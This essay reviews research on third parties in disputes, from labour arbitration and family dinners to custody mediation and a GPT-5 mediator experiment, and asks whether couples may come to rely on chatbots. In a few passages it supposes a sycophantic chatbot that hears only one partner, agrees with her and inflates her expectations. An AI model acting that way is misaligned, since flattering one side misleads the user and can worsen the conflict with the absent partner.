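Some evidence from labour mediation suggests that people respond badly to a mediator's disapproval. *Mediator Tactics and Sources of Conflict* cites a finding that talks were less likely to end in settlement when mediators expressed displeasure with their progress. This is a correlation, and mediators presumably get displeased when talks are already going badly. The paper also notes conflicting findings about pressure from mediators, perhaps because the same tactic can help in one kind of dispute and do harm in another.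 Saying who is at fault is harsher than the disapproval these mediators expressed, and its effect may also depend on the dispute.

### Habit or temperament

The 1987 experiment followed people through a single hearing, so it could not test the narcotic effect, which concerns what people do in their next dispute. Most of the evidence on that effect comes from unions and public employers, who bargain again every year or two and leave records.

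Thomas Kochan and Jean Baderschneider studied police and firefighter bargaining in New York State in *Dependence on Impasse Procedures* (1978). Under the state's Taylor Law, a city and a union that reached an impasse could get outside help. For most of the period this meant factfinding, in which a neutral person looks into the dispute and recommends a settlement, but the law later changed to provide for arbitration. Over the first five rounds of bargaining, the share of city-union pairs that went to impasse rose from 41% to 47%, 59%, 61% and then 65%. Buffalo went to impasse every time it bargained with either union, while 15% of police units and 8% of firefighter units never did.

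This looks like dependence, but some pairs may just be bad at getting on. A simple model shows why it is hard to tell the two apart:

chance of using the procedure this round = a + h × (used it last round)

The last term is 1 if the pair used the procedure last round and 0 if it didn't. The trait a is fixed for each pair and measures how quarrelsome it is. The habit h is the extra chance that a pair uses the procedure because it did so last round, which is the narcotic effect in the strict sense.

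Suppose there is no habit (h = 0), and that half of all pairs are quarrelsome and use the procedure in 80% of rounds, while the other half use it in 20%. Of the pairs that used it last round, four in five are quarrelsome, so on average they have a 68% chance of using it again (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%). Pairs that settled on their own last round have only a 32% chance. Someone comparing these two figures would infer a strong habit, although there is none. The figures would be the same if all pairs were identical, with a = 0.32 and a real habit of h = 0.36.

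Longer histories help separate habit from temperament. We can compare pairs that used the procedure two rounds ago but not last round with pairs that used it in neither round. If all pairs are identical and habit explains everything, only last round matters, so both groups have a 32% chance of using it now. If temperament explains everything, the first group has a 50% chance and the second about 24%, because two rounds without the procedure are better evidence of an easygoing pair than one.

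Butler and Ehrenberg (1981), in *Estimating the Narcotic Effect of Public Sector Impasse Procedures*, reanalysed the New York records to separate habit from temperament. They found a narcotic effect, in which using the procedure makes a pair more likely to use it again, in the early years, but it reversed in the later years. One of their tests compared pairs that had used the procedure equally often but in a different order. If only a fixed temperament matters, a pair that uses the procedure in two rounds out of three is equally likely to do so in any order. In the later rounds, 23 pairs used the procedure twice and then settled on their own, while only 7 settled on their own and then used it twice. Temperament alone would give about 14 of each. Using the procedure seemed to put pairs off it, and Butler and Ehrenberg suggested that the awards had disappointed them or that the novelty had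 worn off.

In a reply published alongside the reanalysis, Kochan and Baderschneider objected that Butler and Ehrenberg had dropped pairs for poor reasons, such as a gap in the record left by a three-year contract. With those pairs restored, the counts were 11 and 10, and the reversal disappeared. They also objected that pairs that always or never went to impasse add no information to the test, since their histories contain no order to compare. In the fuller sample, 37 of 136 pairs used the procedure in all three later rounds, and these were the pairs that worried policymakers most.

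Butler and Ehrenberg also found a negative effect in regressions that gave each city its own baseline. Here too, Kochan and Baderschneider argued, a constant user like Buffalo contributes nothing to the estimate, because its habit can't be separated from its baseline. They preferred to explain Buffalo's record by measured causes of impasses rather than by an unnamed trait. They also thought that part of the disagreement was about terminology. People in collective bargaining often use "narcotic effect" to mean any heavy reliance on a procedure, while Butler and Ehrenberg meant only the reliance caused by having used it before. In *The Narcotic Effect of Impasse-Resolution Procedures*, Chelius and Extejt (1985) describe the two sides as agreeing on a narcotic effect in the early years and disagreeing about the rest.

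The fear that couples will come to depend on chatbots concerns the strict meaning. People worry about couples who open ChatGPT in every argument, but such a couple's record, like Buffalo's, never varies, so it can't be used to separate habit from temperament.

Temporary circumstances, as well as temperament and habit, can lead to repeated use. Hansen and Davalloo (2023) faced the same problem in *Persistent Marijuana Use* and allowed for temporary shocks that last beyond the period in which they begin. For example, Joe's night shifts could lead him and Dana to consult a chatbot every week for three months, then stop when his rota changes. While it lasted, this would look like a habit in the records, even though neither of them has a quarrelsome temperament or has come to need help.

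### Learning to settle without a judge

Bolton and Katok saw a more basic problem in the labour studies. Researchers had assumed that if the history of a pair of bargainers affected their chance of a dispute, arbitration was the reason. But people who bargain repeatedly also learn about each other. Bolton and Katok cite a 1980 study by Reder and Neumann of strikes in American manufacturing, where arbitration wasn't available. Pairs with more experience of each other had fewer strikes, apparently because they had worked out conventions for handling different situations. If pairs get better at settling with practice, a fall in disputes under arbitration doesn't prove that arbitration is harmless, because they might have improved faster without it.

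Bolton and Katok's own experiment could test this, because some pairs had an arbitrator and others didn't. From the first six rounds to the last six, disputes fell by 63% in pairs without an arbitrator and by 40% in pairs with one throughout. The students learned almost entirely from their failures. In one of the estimates, each past dispute cut a pair's chance of another by about 21 percentage points without an arbitrator and by about 11 with one. The estimates also used a separate baseline for each pair, so differences in how quarrelsome the pairs were shouldn't explain the result. Bolton and Katok call this slower learning a narcotic effect. The evidence is decent but not overwhelming, since the simplest version of the estimate wasn't statistically significant, and neither were the estimates for the group with the biased arbitrator.

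Practice without an arbitrator did surprisingly little to prevent disputes once one was introduced. Pairs that had already bargained alone for six rounds had disputes in 40% of rounds with an arbitrator, about as often as beginners facing a similar arbitrator (37%). Bolton and Katok take this as a sign that what people learn in one setting doesn't carry over well to another. This may also be encouraging, because skills that people lose when an arbitrator is introduced might return when the arbitrator leaves. None of their six groups tested whether this happens, which is the most important question for over-reliance.

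Real bargainers can learn under arbitration too. Bolton and Katok cite a study by Lester of police and firefighters in New Jersey from 1978 to 1987, in which the two sides increasingly reached agreements without an arbitrator's award. Lester attributed this mainly to experience of the system and of how others behaved in it. The improvement isn't always steady. In British Columbia, school boards and teachers agreed to use a formula based on private-sector pay, and about 3% of their pay negotiations ended in a dispute in 1971. The boards thought the resulting raises were too generous and refused to use the formula again, and in 1972 over 60% of negotiations ended in a dispute.

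A chatbot might slow learning in the same way if it makes failing to agree less painful. The students learned because they lost everything in a dispute with no arbitrator, and they learned more slowly when their losses were small. If a chatbot only gives its opinion, Dana and Joe still have a dirty kitchen and a reason to do better next time. If it writes every apology, they might make up so quickly that neither works out what went wrong.

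Factfinders' recommendations in the early New York years didn't bind anyone, so they are the closest match in the labour record to a chatbot's advice. Both sides of the statistical argument found a narcotic effect in those years, which suggests that people can come to rely on an outsider who has no power to decide. But union leaders can use an outsider as cover with their members, and Dana, who has no members, probably needs cover less. On the other hand, a chatbot's easy availability makes reliance more likely, since a factfinder came only when talks had formally broken down.

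Leaving bargainers entirely alone also has drawbacks. *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Disputes*, an analysis of a large sample of American public-sector contracts, found that strikes were most costly in places with no explicit framework for bargaining or resolving disputes. IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution*, a review for policymakers, warns that dispute procedures may be addictive and that the common ones lead to more disputes than strikes and lockouts do. It still recommends a non-binding stage, such as mediation, before any binding one, because this can lower unrealistic expectations. A chatbot that hears from both Dana and Joe could do this, but one that hears only from Dana and agrees with her may well raise her expectations.

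## Observations of relatives and friends who step in

Relatives often join a quarrel without being asked, and usually know both people in it. Vuchinich, Emery and Cassidy recorded dinners in the homes of 52 American families for *Family Members as Third Parties in Dyadic Family Conflict*. They set up a camera, told each family to eat as usual, and left.

They then looked for conflicts, which began when people opposed each other in at least two consecutive turns and ended after three turns without opposition. A turn was everything one person said before someone else spoke or the talk stopped. For each turn in conflicts that drew in a third person, they coded whether the speaker was one of the two "fighters" or a third party, whom the speaker sided with or against, and what the speaker was doing. A third party could keep the fight going, use authority to stop it, mediate, change the subject,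 or carry on with unrelated talk.

In one example, a mother objects to her daughter's plan to have friends over on Saturday, when the family is going to Grandma's. The father tells the daughter not to argue, which counts as continuing the fight on the mother's side. The daughter's brother suggests that the friends come in the morning, which counts as mediation. The daughter tells him to stay out of it, he calls her a jerk, and the two of them become the fighters. The father orders them both to stop, and the mother asks him about a big tomato. The fight ends in a "standoff", meaning that the family drops the matter without resolving it.

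Third parties joined 67 of the 176 conflicts. They took sides in 54.3% of their moves, and about 85% of those moves kept the conflict going. About 70% of their other moves were attempts to end it. Third parties also joined more often at larger dinners, from 21% of conflicts with three people present to 62% with six. Availability apparently affects how often third parties step in, which is relevant to chatbots because they are always available.

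Most conflicts (64.5%) ended in a standoff and only 9.3% in a compromise, and third parties made little difference to either rate. People who fear that chatbots will weaken couples' ability to resolve conflicts may therefore overestimate how often people resolve them without chatbots, at least at dinner. One side gave in about half as often when a third party had joined (13.4% against 27.6%). Perhaps an ally makes it easier to hold out, but giving in quickly also ends a conflict before anyone can join it.

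### Why the joined conflicts lasted longer

Conflicts with a third party lasted 11.2 turns on average, against 3.7 for the rest. Third parties took 3.5 of the 11.2 turns themselves, but the people in the original conflict still took 7.7, about twice as many as when nobody joined. This looks like evidence that outsiders prolong quarrels.

Timing is a bigger problem. Short quarrels often end before anyone can join, so the quarrels that third parties join will tend to be longer even if outsiders change nothing. Suppose that every quarrel lasts at least two turns and then always has an 82% chance of going on for another, whether or not anyone has joined, and that each extra turn has a 13.5% chance of bringing in the first third party. These figures reproduce the overall average length of the dinner conflicts and the share that third parties joined. In this model, quarrels that third parties join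 last 10.0 turns on average and the others 4.4, even though third parties have no effect on length.

Timing alone could therefore account for about three-quarters of the gap. The model isn't a perfect fit. Its third parties join after 4.4 turns on average, while the real ones joined after the fighters had taken only 3.2. After that, the real quarrels went on longer than the model predicts, so the third parties may have prolonged them somewhat.

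Another possibility is that people join quarrels that are already bad. Ross and Martin (1995), in *The Development of Aggression within Sibling Conflict*, observed physical aggression between young siblings in 40 families. Parents responded to half of it, and were more likely to respond if the victim had cried. Immigrant couples interviewed for *Muslim Immigrant Men's and Women's Attitudes Towards Intimate Partner Violence* agreed that families call in the couple's parents when a marital conflict is severe. One Moroccan man recommended this to couples who "end up fighting constantly". If researchers compared such couples with those who never called anyone, the parents' involvement would look harmful even if it had helped.

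The severity of a conflict probably explains much of why people turn to friends and relatives in a crisis, but less of why they confide in them about everyday disagreements. *Relational Turbulence and Openness to Social Network Support for Marital Conflicts* (2022) asked 479 married adults about a disagreement with their spouse, and 292 had discussed it with a friend or relative. People whose marriages were going through more turbulence were not significantly more likely to have done so. This is only partial evidence against the idea that trouble drives people to outsiders, because the seriousness of a single disagreement may not match how turbulent the marriage is.

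### Taking sides and making peace

How a third party joins a conflict may matter more than whether one joins. When a third party's first move at a family dinner continued the fight, an average of 7.68 further conflict moves followed, compared with 2.89 after any other first move. The difference is large but statistically weak (p < .10), meaning that chance alone would produce one this big in somewhat under a tenth of such studies. The test also treated every conflict as independent, although some families supplied several.

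People may also intervene more calmly when a quarrel is calm. *Third Parties Mirror the Aggression of the Antagonists*, a study of video recordings, found that the aggression of the people fighting and the aggression of those who stepped in influenced each other. It suggests that outsiders therefore tend to calm mild conflicts and inflame severe ones. Similarly, someone at dinner might change the subject during a mild disagreement but take sides in a bitter one.

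Vuchinich and colleagues also counted what happened from one turn to the next, which avoids some of the problems with comparing whole quarrels. When a third party continued the conflict and a fighter spoke next, the fighter continued it too in 64 of 76 cases (84%). This is close to the rate at which fighters answered each other's hostile moves with hostility (87%). After a third party's peaceful or unrelated remark, the fighter continued the conflict in 37 of 64 cases (58%).

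This modestly supports the fear that chatbots will act as referees. If ChatGPT tells Dana and Joe that Joe is being selfish, it does roughly what the father did when he backed the mother about Saturday. But the father had a stake in the trip to Grandma's, and the daughter may have resented being outnumbered by her parents more than being judged.

### Parents and fights between siblings

Research on siblings has tested whether an outsider can escalate a conflict by emboldening the weaker side. Felson and Russo argued in 1988 that a younger child who expects a parent's protection will be more willing to challenge a stronger sibling. Their study, as described in Casey's *The relationship between parental intervention into sibling conflict...* (1997), used data on 292 children in grades four to seven and their parents. Siblings were most aggressive where parents punished the older child (21.5%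 of parents) and least aggressive where parents punished neither (16.1% of parents).

The pattern fits the theory, but parents may well punish an older child because that child hits more, and parents of peaceful children have little to punish. Casey also objects that Felson and Russo didn't clearly define punishment and that it is unclear whether the parents were present during the fights.

In a 1992 experiment that Casey describes, by contrast, Adams and Kelley randomly assigned 30 mothers to use time-outs, to make an aggressive child do more than make up for the harm, or to serve as controls. Both methods significantly reduced aggression between the siblings. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because the families had sought help with fighting and averaged at least two fights a day, and the mothers kept count themselves. Still, a parent who steps in firmly doesn't necessarily make children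 fight more. But these children may have fought less simply to avoid the penalty, rather than because they got better at settling disputes.

In *Parental Responses to Sibling Conflict*, Kramer, Perozynski and Chung (1999) studied what parents do when they can hear a fight start. In 88 families, two siblings between about 3 and 9 years old played at home with microphones hidden in their suspenders. One parent listened on a speaker in another room for 45 minutes and responded as usual, and the other parent did the same on another day. The researchers scheduled the visits for late afternoon, when children are often tired and hungry. The parents didn't know the researchers were interested in conflict.

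| What the parent did | Average length of conflict | More conflict afterwards than expected by chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 43 seconds | Yes |
| Helped the children talk or solve it themselves | 83 seconds | No |
| Punished, ordered or distracted them | 106 seconds | Only when mothers did this with younger pairs |

As at the family dinners, conflicts lasted longer when parents intervened, but parents took about 28 seconds to step in, so some shorter conflicts may have ended before they could. When parents stayed out, the children were more likely to start fighting again. Whether ignoring the children or talking to them looks better therefore depends on whether a study measures the length of the conflict or what happens afterwards. Kramer and colleagues point out that a short conflict may not have been resolved. Likewise, for a couple who use a chatbot, a long conversation about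 the cleaning may be better than a short row that soon starts again.

The results also depended on age. Younger pairs whose parents more often left them to handle conflicts themselves were more hostile towards each other. Older pairs whose mothers intervened more were less warm and involved with each other, even if the mothers helped them talk. Kramer and colleagues suggest that older children know how to resolve conflicts but may choose not to, and may dislike pressure to get along. Most adults are presumably more like the older children in this respect. But these are correlations, and mothers may have stepped in because the children were already getting on badly.

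The Christian Science Monitor's *Parents can keep siblings from fighting* describes a study of 185 families with teenagers. Punishment and other authoritarian responses seemed to make sibling relations worse. This fits the idea that older children need less control, but here too parents may have become stricter because their teenagers fought.

Parents could also encourage children to solve the problem themselves and offer help if they get stuck. Kramer and colleagues call this active nonintervention, and think it could support children while they practise resolving conflicts. They recorded it only eight times, compared with 323 cases in which parents ignored the conflict. *Mediation as a method of parent intervention* also reports that parents rarely encourage children to resolve conflicts on their own. A chatbot could easily do this by asking Dana whether she has told Joe any of this yet.

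None of these observations tests over-reliance directly. Kramer and colleagues tracked whether fighting resumed during the same visit, which doesn't show how siblings handle a dispute when no parent is around. The University of New Hampshire's *Recommendations for Parents on Managing Sibling Conflict and Aggression* (2025) advises parents to stay neutral while helping children discuss each other's perspective and propose their own solutions. It predicts that children who practise this will need less mediation. Trials of mediation training for parents offer better evidence on that prediction.

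### Friends who hear one side

A friend who listens to someone complain about a partner resembles a private chatbot more than a parent in the next room does, because the friend usually hears one account and can't watch the argument. But friends don't necessarily echo what they hear. Julien and colleagues (2000), in *Interaction structure of husbands' and wives' disclosure of marital conflict...*, coded spouses' conversations with a best friend about marital conflict. Unhappy spouses expressed more negative and fewer positive views of marriage than their friends did. Happy and unhappy spouses didn't differ in how often the conversation fell into patterns of interference with the marriage.

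The influence also went both ways. Friends of satisfied wives were more likely to get support for positive remarks about marriage than the wives were for theirs, and the same was true of friends of dissatisfied husbands. A friend can therefore bring some goodwill into a conversation that began as a complaint. A sycophantic chatbot would be less likely to do this, although one that asked what Joe does well might.

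Confiding can also make a conflict easier to bear. UT Austin's *Couples Weather Bickering With a Little Help from Their Friends* describes research led by Lisa Neff that found that having good friends and relatives to turn to eased the stress of everyday marital conflict. This relief is a real benefit, but it doesn't necessarily make people better at settling disputes. Someone who feels better after talking to a friend may go home ready to discuss the problem, or may no longer feel any need to.

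Some evidence suggests that people use outsiders alongside their partners rather than instead of them. In *How People Manage Relationship Problems*, a Greek study, people said they were most likely to try to solve a problem with their partner. Getting advice and support from friends, relatives or psychologists came second, ahead of avoiding the problem, and they expected to combine strategies. But people were predicting their own behavior, and they may act less sensibly after an argument. Kee (2024), in *Does My Friend Like My Romantic Partner*, studied 284 young adult partners and their friends. Women who often talked to their partner about problems in the relationship also reported that it was going better. Confiding in a friend or a chatbot could do harm if it replaced those conversations, though couples who get on well probably also find it easier to talk about problems.

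Outsiders' advice may have less influence than people who worry about chatbots assume. In the study of 479 married adults, those in more turbulent marriages were more inclined to argue against a hypothetical supportive message and criticize its source. Joe might react the same way to ChatGPT, particularly if Dana reads its advice aloud.

### The two studies behind the fears

Chan and colleagues cite an article by Klein and Milardo for the fear of escalation. That article is about support and criticism, and people can get either from a friend without competing for a verdict in their favor. Support might still escalate a conflict if it convinces one partner that they don't need to compromise. The friend would then be acting more as an ally than as a referee, and the conflict could escalate even if neither partner cared who had won.

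The study by Adebayo and colleagues, which Chan and colleagues cite on over-reliance, is closer to the fear. It warns of dependence on outside advice, increased conflict, and biased interference by relatives or friends that could divide a couple and leave one or both partners feeling unsupported. However, its subject is marital stability, which is a poor measure of whether couples can solve problems on their own, because a couple may stay married while taking every argument to a relative, or part despite settling things well by themselves.

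## Mediation programmes followed over time

Psychologists worried about over-reliance on third parties long before chatbots. Kramer and colleagues quote a 1982 warning by Bank and Kahn that parents who step into children's quarrels may deprive them of the "birthright of learning" to work out problems on their own. Researchers have since come close to testing this by training some parents to mediate and then observing how their children argue.

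### Teaching parents to mediate

Siddiqui and Ross (2004), in *Mediation as a Method of Parent Intervention in Children's Disputes*, randomly assigned 48 Canadian families to a mediation group or a control group. Two children, aged about eight and five on average, took part from each family. Mothers in the mediation group had 60 to 90 minutes of training, in which they practised mediating while a researcher played the children.

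A mother trained in mediation starts by explaining that she will help but won't take sides or solve the problem, and gets the children to agree to rules such as no interrupting. She asks each child in turn for their side, sums it up and points out what they have in common. Then she asks about their goals and feelings, and may have each child repeat the other's points. Finally she asks both for solutions, tests these with "what if" questions, and lets the children decide, checking that both accept the result.

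For a week, the mothers reported their children's conflicts to a voicemail diary. Trained mothers reported mediating 2.5 times on average, compared with 0.4 for control mothers, and pushing a decision of their own 0.2 times, compared with 1.6. Each family then came to a laboratory to discuss a recurring quarrel. These discussions took longer with trained mothers (7.9 minutes against 5.1), but the children took a larger part in resolving the quarrel. The mother came up with the idea that settled the dispute in 1 of the 24 mediation families, compared with 8 of the 24 control families. The younger child did so in 7 mediation families and 1 control family.

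The younger children in the mediation group also seemed less keen on having someone else decide their disputes. When interviewers asked who should resolve recurring disputes, 33% of them chose parents, compared with 75% of the younger children in the control group. This is roughly the opposite of a narcotic effect, although children's opinions may not predict how they act in their next fight.

In Siddiqui and Ross's study, disputes often recurred after mediation. A month later, 10 mothers trained in mediation and 14 control mothers said the same dispute had come up again, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trained mothers did report more improvement in their children's conflicts overall, but they knew what the training was for. The study didn't test how the children settled disputes without their mother.

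In *Training parents to mediate sibling disputes affects children's negotiation and conflict understanding*, Smith and Ross (2007) randomly assigned 48 families to groups with or without mediation training for parents. When siblings discussed a recurring conflict on their own, those with trained parents were less negative. They also knew more about each other's perspective and better understood how interpretation affects judgments of blame. In a later trial, researchers videotaped siblings negotiating with a parent three and seven weeks after the training, and alone seven months after it. Children of trained parents were more likely to suggest plans, ask each other for plans, and talk about their own and each other's feelings.

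The children of trained parents seem to have done somewhat better alone, when they should have done worse if having a mediator made children dependent. But control parents also intervened, often by deciding the outcome, so these trials mostly compare two kinds of third party. Trained parents may also have kept mediating at home for months, in which case their children went without a mediator only while they were being recorded. The trials therefore suggest that children learn more from a parent who leaves the decision to them than from the usual mix of deciding for them and staying out of it, but they don't show that children learn more than they would with no third party.

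There is also little evidence. Tucker and Finkelhor (2015) systematically reviewed programmes to reduce sibling conflict and found only five, two of which trained parents in mediation. *Strengthening Sibling Relationships* (2024) describes the gains from these programmes as small.

Another approach is to teach the children themselves to mediate. Siddiqui and Ross describe school programmes in which trained students were still using the steps months later, at home as well as at school. Untrained students mostly left conflicts unresolved or had an adult deal with them. A chatbot that explained its method might teach it to users in a similar way, if they were interested enough to learn it.

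### Twelve years after a custody dispute

The longest follow-up concerns parents who fought over custody. Robert Emery, a psychologist and mediator, worked with 71 families who had asked a Virginia court for a contested hearing. Emery (2012) explains in *Renegotiating Family Relationships* that a coin flip decided whether parents would try mediation or continue with the legal case. Those who mediated spent about six hours in mediation. Emery's workshop slides on the website Effective Child Therapy describe the families as the "worst 10%".

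Twelve years later, 30% of the nonresidential parents who had mediated saw their children weekly, compared with 9% of those who had gone through the courts. Weekly phone calls were also more common among parents who had mediated, at 54% compared with 13%. These parents had more opportunities to argue with their former partners, but *Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001) reports no associated rise in conflict over parenting. According to Emery, a later analysis found less of this conflict among parents who had mediated.

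Parents who mediated also changed their arrangements more often, 1.4 times on average against 0.3. *Child custody mediation and litigation* attributes most of the changes to cooperation and flexibility, and the low level of conflict fits that explanation better than the possibility that the agreements kept failing. If the parents had worked out the changes by themselves, this would be good evidence against over-reliance. However, Emery and colleagues looked for changes in court records, which may not show who helped the parents agree and would miss informal changes.

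Other results were less favourable. Emery and colleagues found no difference between the groups in parents' or children's mental health after 12 years, and mothers were about equally satisfied in both. Sbarra and Emery found in *Coparenting conflict, nonacceptance, and depression among divorced adults* that parents who mediated had more trouble accepting the end of the marriage. Emery designed the form of mediation used in the trial, and warns that other programmes may not work as well.

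The main limitation in applying these findings to chatbots is that the parents' alternative to mediation was a court case. Litigation can turn parents against each other, so mediation may look good partly because it kept them out of court. Dana and Joe's alternative to a chatbot is usually to talk to each other or sulk. Still, six hours with a third party evidently didn't leave these parents unable to deal with each other.

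The kind of mediation may matter too. Rudd, Ogle and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 47 cases to ordinary mediation or to one of two versions that focused more on the children's interests. Both versions led to fewer motions, orders and hearings over the next two years than ordinary mediation did.

### Good agreements and good relations

Disputes between friends or neighbours usually get much less of a mediator's time. Pruitt (1995), in *Process and Outcome in Community Mediation*, reviews ten years of research based at the Buffalo centre where McGillicuddy and colleagues compared mediators with and without the power to rule. One part followed 73 cases from Buffalo and Elmira, New York, each mediated in a single session of about 75 minutes. Researchers interviewed the disputants right after the session and again by phone four to eight months later.

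Disputants did better in the long run if they had worked on the problem together during the mediation session and thought the process was fair. Those who had reached an agreement, felt satisfied or achieved their goals did no better than those who hadn't. Having a clear and workable agreement didn't help either.

This may be partly because neighbours who can solve a problem together in front of a mediator would have got on better anyway. Even so, these results give reason to doubt that people's feelings about a chatbot right after using it show whether it helped.

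Pruitt also reports that mediation went worse when the dispute had already escalated and when it involved abstract principles of right and wrong. Mediators helped most by structuring the issues and challenging people to think about them. The finding about principles gives some support to the fear of chatbots acting as referees, since asking a chatbot who is in the wrong brings those principles in from the start.

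### Asking for solutions or supplying them

Researchers for the Maryland courts sat in on mediations, recorded which techniques the mediators used, and followed up with the disputants months later. They did this for small claims in the Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016) and for 135 custody cases in the Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*. The table shows what tended to happen when mediators used more of each technique.

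| Technique | Small claims | Custody |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the disputants for solutions | More agreements. Later, more people said they had changed their approach to conflict, and fewer cases returned to court for enforcement | More agreements. Parents felt more able to work together |
| Offering opinions and solutions | No clear effect at first. Later, people were less satisfied and less likely to say they had changed their approach to conflict | No clear effect |
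| Meeting each side alone | People felt more powerless. Later, they had less faith in their ability to talk and make a difference, and more cases returned to court | Parents thought better of the mediator but felt more hopeless about the situation |

Asking for solutions did best in both settings. Slides from the Supreme Court of Ohio (2018) summarising wider research also list it among the techniques more likely to help than harm both settlement and relationships. In that research, recommending a settlement and holding private meetings during mediation both have mixed results.

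The results for offering solutions fit the idea that people learn less when someone else does the thinking. They are also consistent with Pruitt and Johnson's finding that a mediator's suggestion helps people concede without losing face, because a suggestion could help settle the current dispute without helping people settle the next one. But the custody study found no such harm, so the evidence against offering solutions is weaker than the evidence for asking. This matters for chatbots because people mostly go to them for answers.

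The custody mediators did worst when they were directive, a category that covered enforcing guidelines, explaining one parent to the other, and advocating for one parent's ideas. Parents whose mediators did more of this were less likely to feel that the mediator had listened to them, and they filed more adversarial motions over the next year. Advocating for one parent's ideas is close to what a referee does. Explaining one parent to the other is what the couple in Wang and Luppi's collection wanted when they asked ChatGPT to "translate", and they liked it. Because the study grouped these behaviours together, it can't show which of them led to the worse outcomes.

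Custody mediators who mostly reflected back what parents said got fewer agreements, but six months later those parents felt more able to work together. This seems consistent with Bush and Folger's view that mediation should aim at more than a settlement.

None of these comparisons used random assignment. *What works in alternative dispute resolution?*, the journal version of the small-claims study, calls its design quasi-experimental. The mediators chose their own techniques, and may have asked for solutions more often when the disputants seemed likely to have some. The small-claims analysis generally adjusted for how complex the case was and how hostile the disputants were, which reduces the problem but can't remove it.

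*What Difference Does ADR Make?*, by Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, compared small-claims litigants who used mediation or a similar process with others who went straight to trial. Cases that settled were less likely to return to court for enforcement within a year. This comparison makes mediation look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out the cases where mediation failed.

### Private meetings with a mediator

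A private meeting between a mediator and one side, known as a caucus, is the part of human mediation most like a private chatbot session. Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy (1988) studied caucuses in the Buffalo hearings in *The role of caucusing in community mediation*. Mediators held caucuses in 32 of the 49 fully recorded hearings, and observers coded what people said with and without the other side in the room.

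Disputants were calmer and more inventive in caucus, when they met the mediator privately, than in joint sessions. Hostile questions fell from 1.4% of their statements to 0.2%, and new proposals rose from 3.2% to 5.6%. Welton and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to propose an idea when the other side isn't there to treat it as a sign of weakness. The mediator can also speak more freely, for example by questioning someone's assumptions or saying something kind about the other person without seeming to take sides.

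However, people also used caucuses to win the mediator over. Self-praise rose from 3.2% of statements to 6.7%, and attacks on the other person's character rose from 1.0% to 2.0%. The other person wasn't there to correct them, and Welton and colleagues think many of these statements were not entirely truthful. They cite earlier research in which mediators tended to recommend solutions that favoured whoever argued most vigorously.

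The mediators may have been swayed too. In joint sessions they spoke well of both sides' positions about equally often. In caucus they spoke well of the complainant's position about three times as often as the other side's, whichever side they were meeting with. The result narrowly missed statistical significance, and complainants may have had better cases. Still, these mediators were trained and had met both people, whereas a chatbot usually hears only from the person with the complaint.

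The Maryland results suggest that private meetings can also do harm later, but mediators don't call them at random. In Buffalo, mediators tended to call them when the disputants had started out arguing more and making fewer proposals, so some of the bad outcomes may come from the disputes themselves. The Resolution Systems Institute, which works on court mediation, points out that the Maryland researchers didn't look at what happened inside the private meetings. The harm could come from how mediators ran them.

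### When nobody hears the other side

A private chatbot session probably has many of the advantages of a caucus. Dana can admit to a chatbot that she doesn't really care about the oven, or try out an offer she isn't ready to make to Joe. She can also praise herself and belittle him without being contradicted.

The Buffalo mediators had ways of limiting the damage. Whenever they held a caucus, they met each side alone at least once. They could also carry an idea from one side to the other without revealing whose it was, so that nobody had to look weak. The private sessions usually led back to a joint one. When the later stages of a hearing included both private and joint sessions, mediators tended to suggest new ideas privately in the middle and then to both sides together at the end. Dana's chatbot can't do any of this unless Joe joins in or she talks to him.

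A private session might work better as preparation for mediation than as part of it. The Ohio slides list private meetings before mediation among the more promising techniques when they focus on building trust, but show mixed results for those held during mediation. A chatbot session in which Dana works out what to say to Joe is a little like a private meeting before mediation, except that Joe has no reason to trust her chatbot.

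Emery describes one couple's separation from each spouse's side to show how much a listener can miss. In Sheila's account, her husband John was cold and took almost no interest in their children. After years of loneliness, she saved some money, found an apartment and left. In John's account, he was a family man who hurried home from work to see his children. One day his wife walked out without warning, with everything planned, and he concluded that she was having an affair.

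Emery thinks some differences between such accounts may be deliberate, but that many arise because the spouses experienced and remember the same marriage differently. Asking Sheila to be honest would therefore not be enough. A chatbot given only her account might reasonably tell her that John had never cared about the children, and one given only his might tell him that she had used him. A mediator who had met them both could ask Sheila about the evenings John remembers spending with the children.

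## Experiments with an AI between the two sides

An AI that both people talk to could ask Sheila about the evenings that John remembers, as a human mediator could. The most direct test of such an AI so far is *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, by James Hale and Jonathan Gratch. They had 164 people argue with each other online, with either an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator.

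### An argument about a jersey

The dispute was a role-play between a buyer and a seller. The buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and thinks the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing and refuses to give a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and who apologises. Like Dana and Joe, they disagree about what happened as well as what to do about it, but the buyer and seller are strangers.

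The sellers were human, and GPT-4o played every buyer. It did so because talks in earlier role-plays usually broke down when a seller answered a buyer's anger with more anger, and many human buyers never got angry. Participants learned afterwards that the buyer was an AI. The two sides took turns writing, and after eight messages either could propose a deal or walk away. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra for a good deal, and nothing extra if the talks failed.

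The mediator could step in after any message. The human mediators were members of the public recruited online. The AI mediator was GPT-5, which wrote a message whenever a smaller model rated the need for one above seven out of ten. Both had nearly the same instructions, which were to let the disputants resolve things themselves if possible and to intervene if, for example, they became hostile or got stuck. Both could also see how much each side cared about each issue, whereas a chatbot in a real quarrel has to infer people's priorities from messages they write while annoyed.

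### Calmer replies, but not clearly more agreements

The talks failed in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. Chance could easily produce differences of this size (p = .53). With fewer than 60 disputes in each group, the results are compatible with the AI lowering the failure rate by about 25 percentage points or raising it by about 11, compared with no mediator.

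The results for emotion were clearer. Hale and Gratch had another model, GPT-4.1, read each message and divide one point among six emotions and a neutral category. For example, it scored the message "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD" 0.9 for anger and 0.1 for neutral. They added up the scores for anger, fear and sadness, and compared the seller's messages directly before and after each intervention. In the disputes with no mediator, the smaller model marked the points where it would have called for one.

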